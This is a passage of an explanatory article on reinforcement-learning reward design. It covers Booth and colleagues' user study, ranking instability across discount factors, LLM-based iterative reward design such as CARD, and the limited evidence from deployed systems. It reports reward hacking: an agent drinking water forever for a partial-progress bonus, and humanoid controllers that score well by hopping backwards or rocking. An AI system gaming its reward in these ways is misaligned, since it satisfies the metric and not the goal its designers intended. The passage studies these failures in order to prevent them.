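Only 47% of participants wrote a reward whose best policy was right for every layout of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but many of these failed when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as credit for partial progress, but the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

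Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was and set its reward to match. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a small bonus for a halfway state can outweigh the goal if the agent can collect it indefinitely. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. This risk is a good reason to rank whole nights instead of single temperatures.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which occurs when a reward suits one algorithm but works badly with others. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with the DDQN algorithm, while the submitted reward scored about 1,000. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because the submitted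 reward may still have been the best for the participant's own settings.

The computational experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One reward that did well with a discount factor of 0.8 was among the worst at 0.99. A designer who tunes a heating reward with one algorithm and then installs another may have to tune it again. These results come from one small grid world, where the true goal was easy to measure.

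Automated systems now do this trial and error much faster by having a language model write and revise the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems and tested 30 variations in their design, only four of which clearly helped. The CARD system includes a version of the trajectory check. It keeps records from earlier rounds and, before training with a new reward, tests whether that reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

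Two of the researchers also rated videos of the resulting robots. Their judgements of success correlated fairly well with the benchmark scores on simple tasks with a robot arm (0.78), but less well for robots assisting patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. A draft reward could therefore match one of these reference rewards exactly and still encourage hopping backwards, which also weakens the case for distance measures.

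### Evidence from working equipment

There is little evidence that any of these checks prevents failures in deployed systems. The experiments with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measured people's choices and simulated landings, and Booth and colleagues worked in a grid of at most 36 squares. Knox and colleagues examined reward formulas without observing cars on the road. A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked doesn't always produce a reckless car, because it may rank a safe trip higher still. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the most obvious loopholes from the rewards they reviewed.

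Loon's balloons and Google's cooling system ran behind separate safety layers, so their good records can't show how much a carefully checked reward would have contributed. Building operators could find out at modest risk by installing controllers with checked rewards in some buildings and controllers with unchecked rewards in similar ones, all behind identical safety filters, and counting how often each filter intervened.
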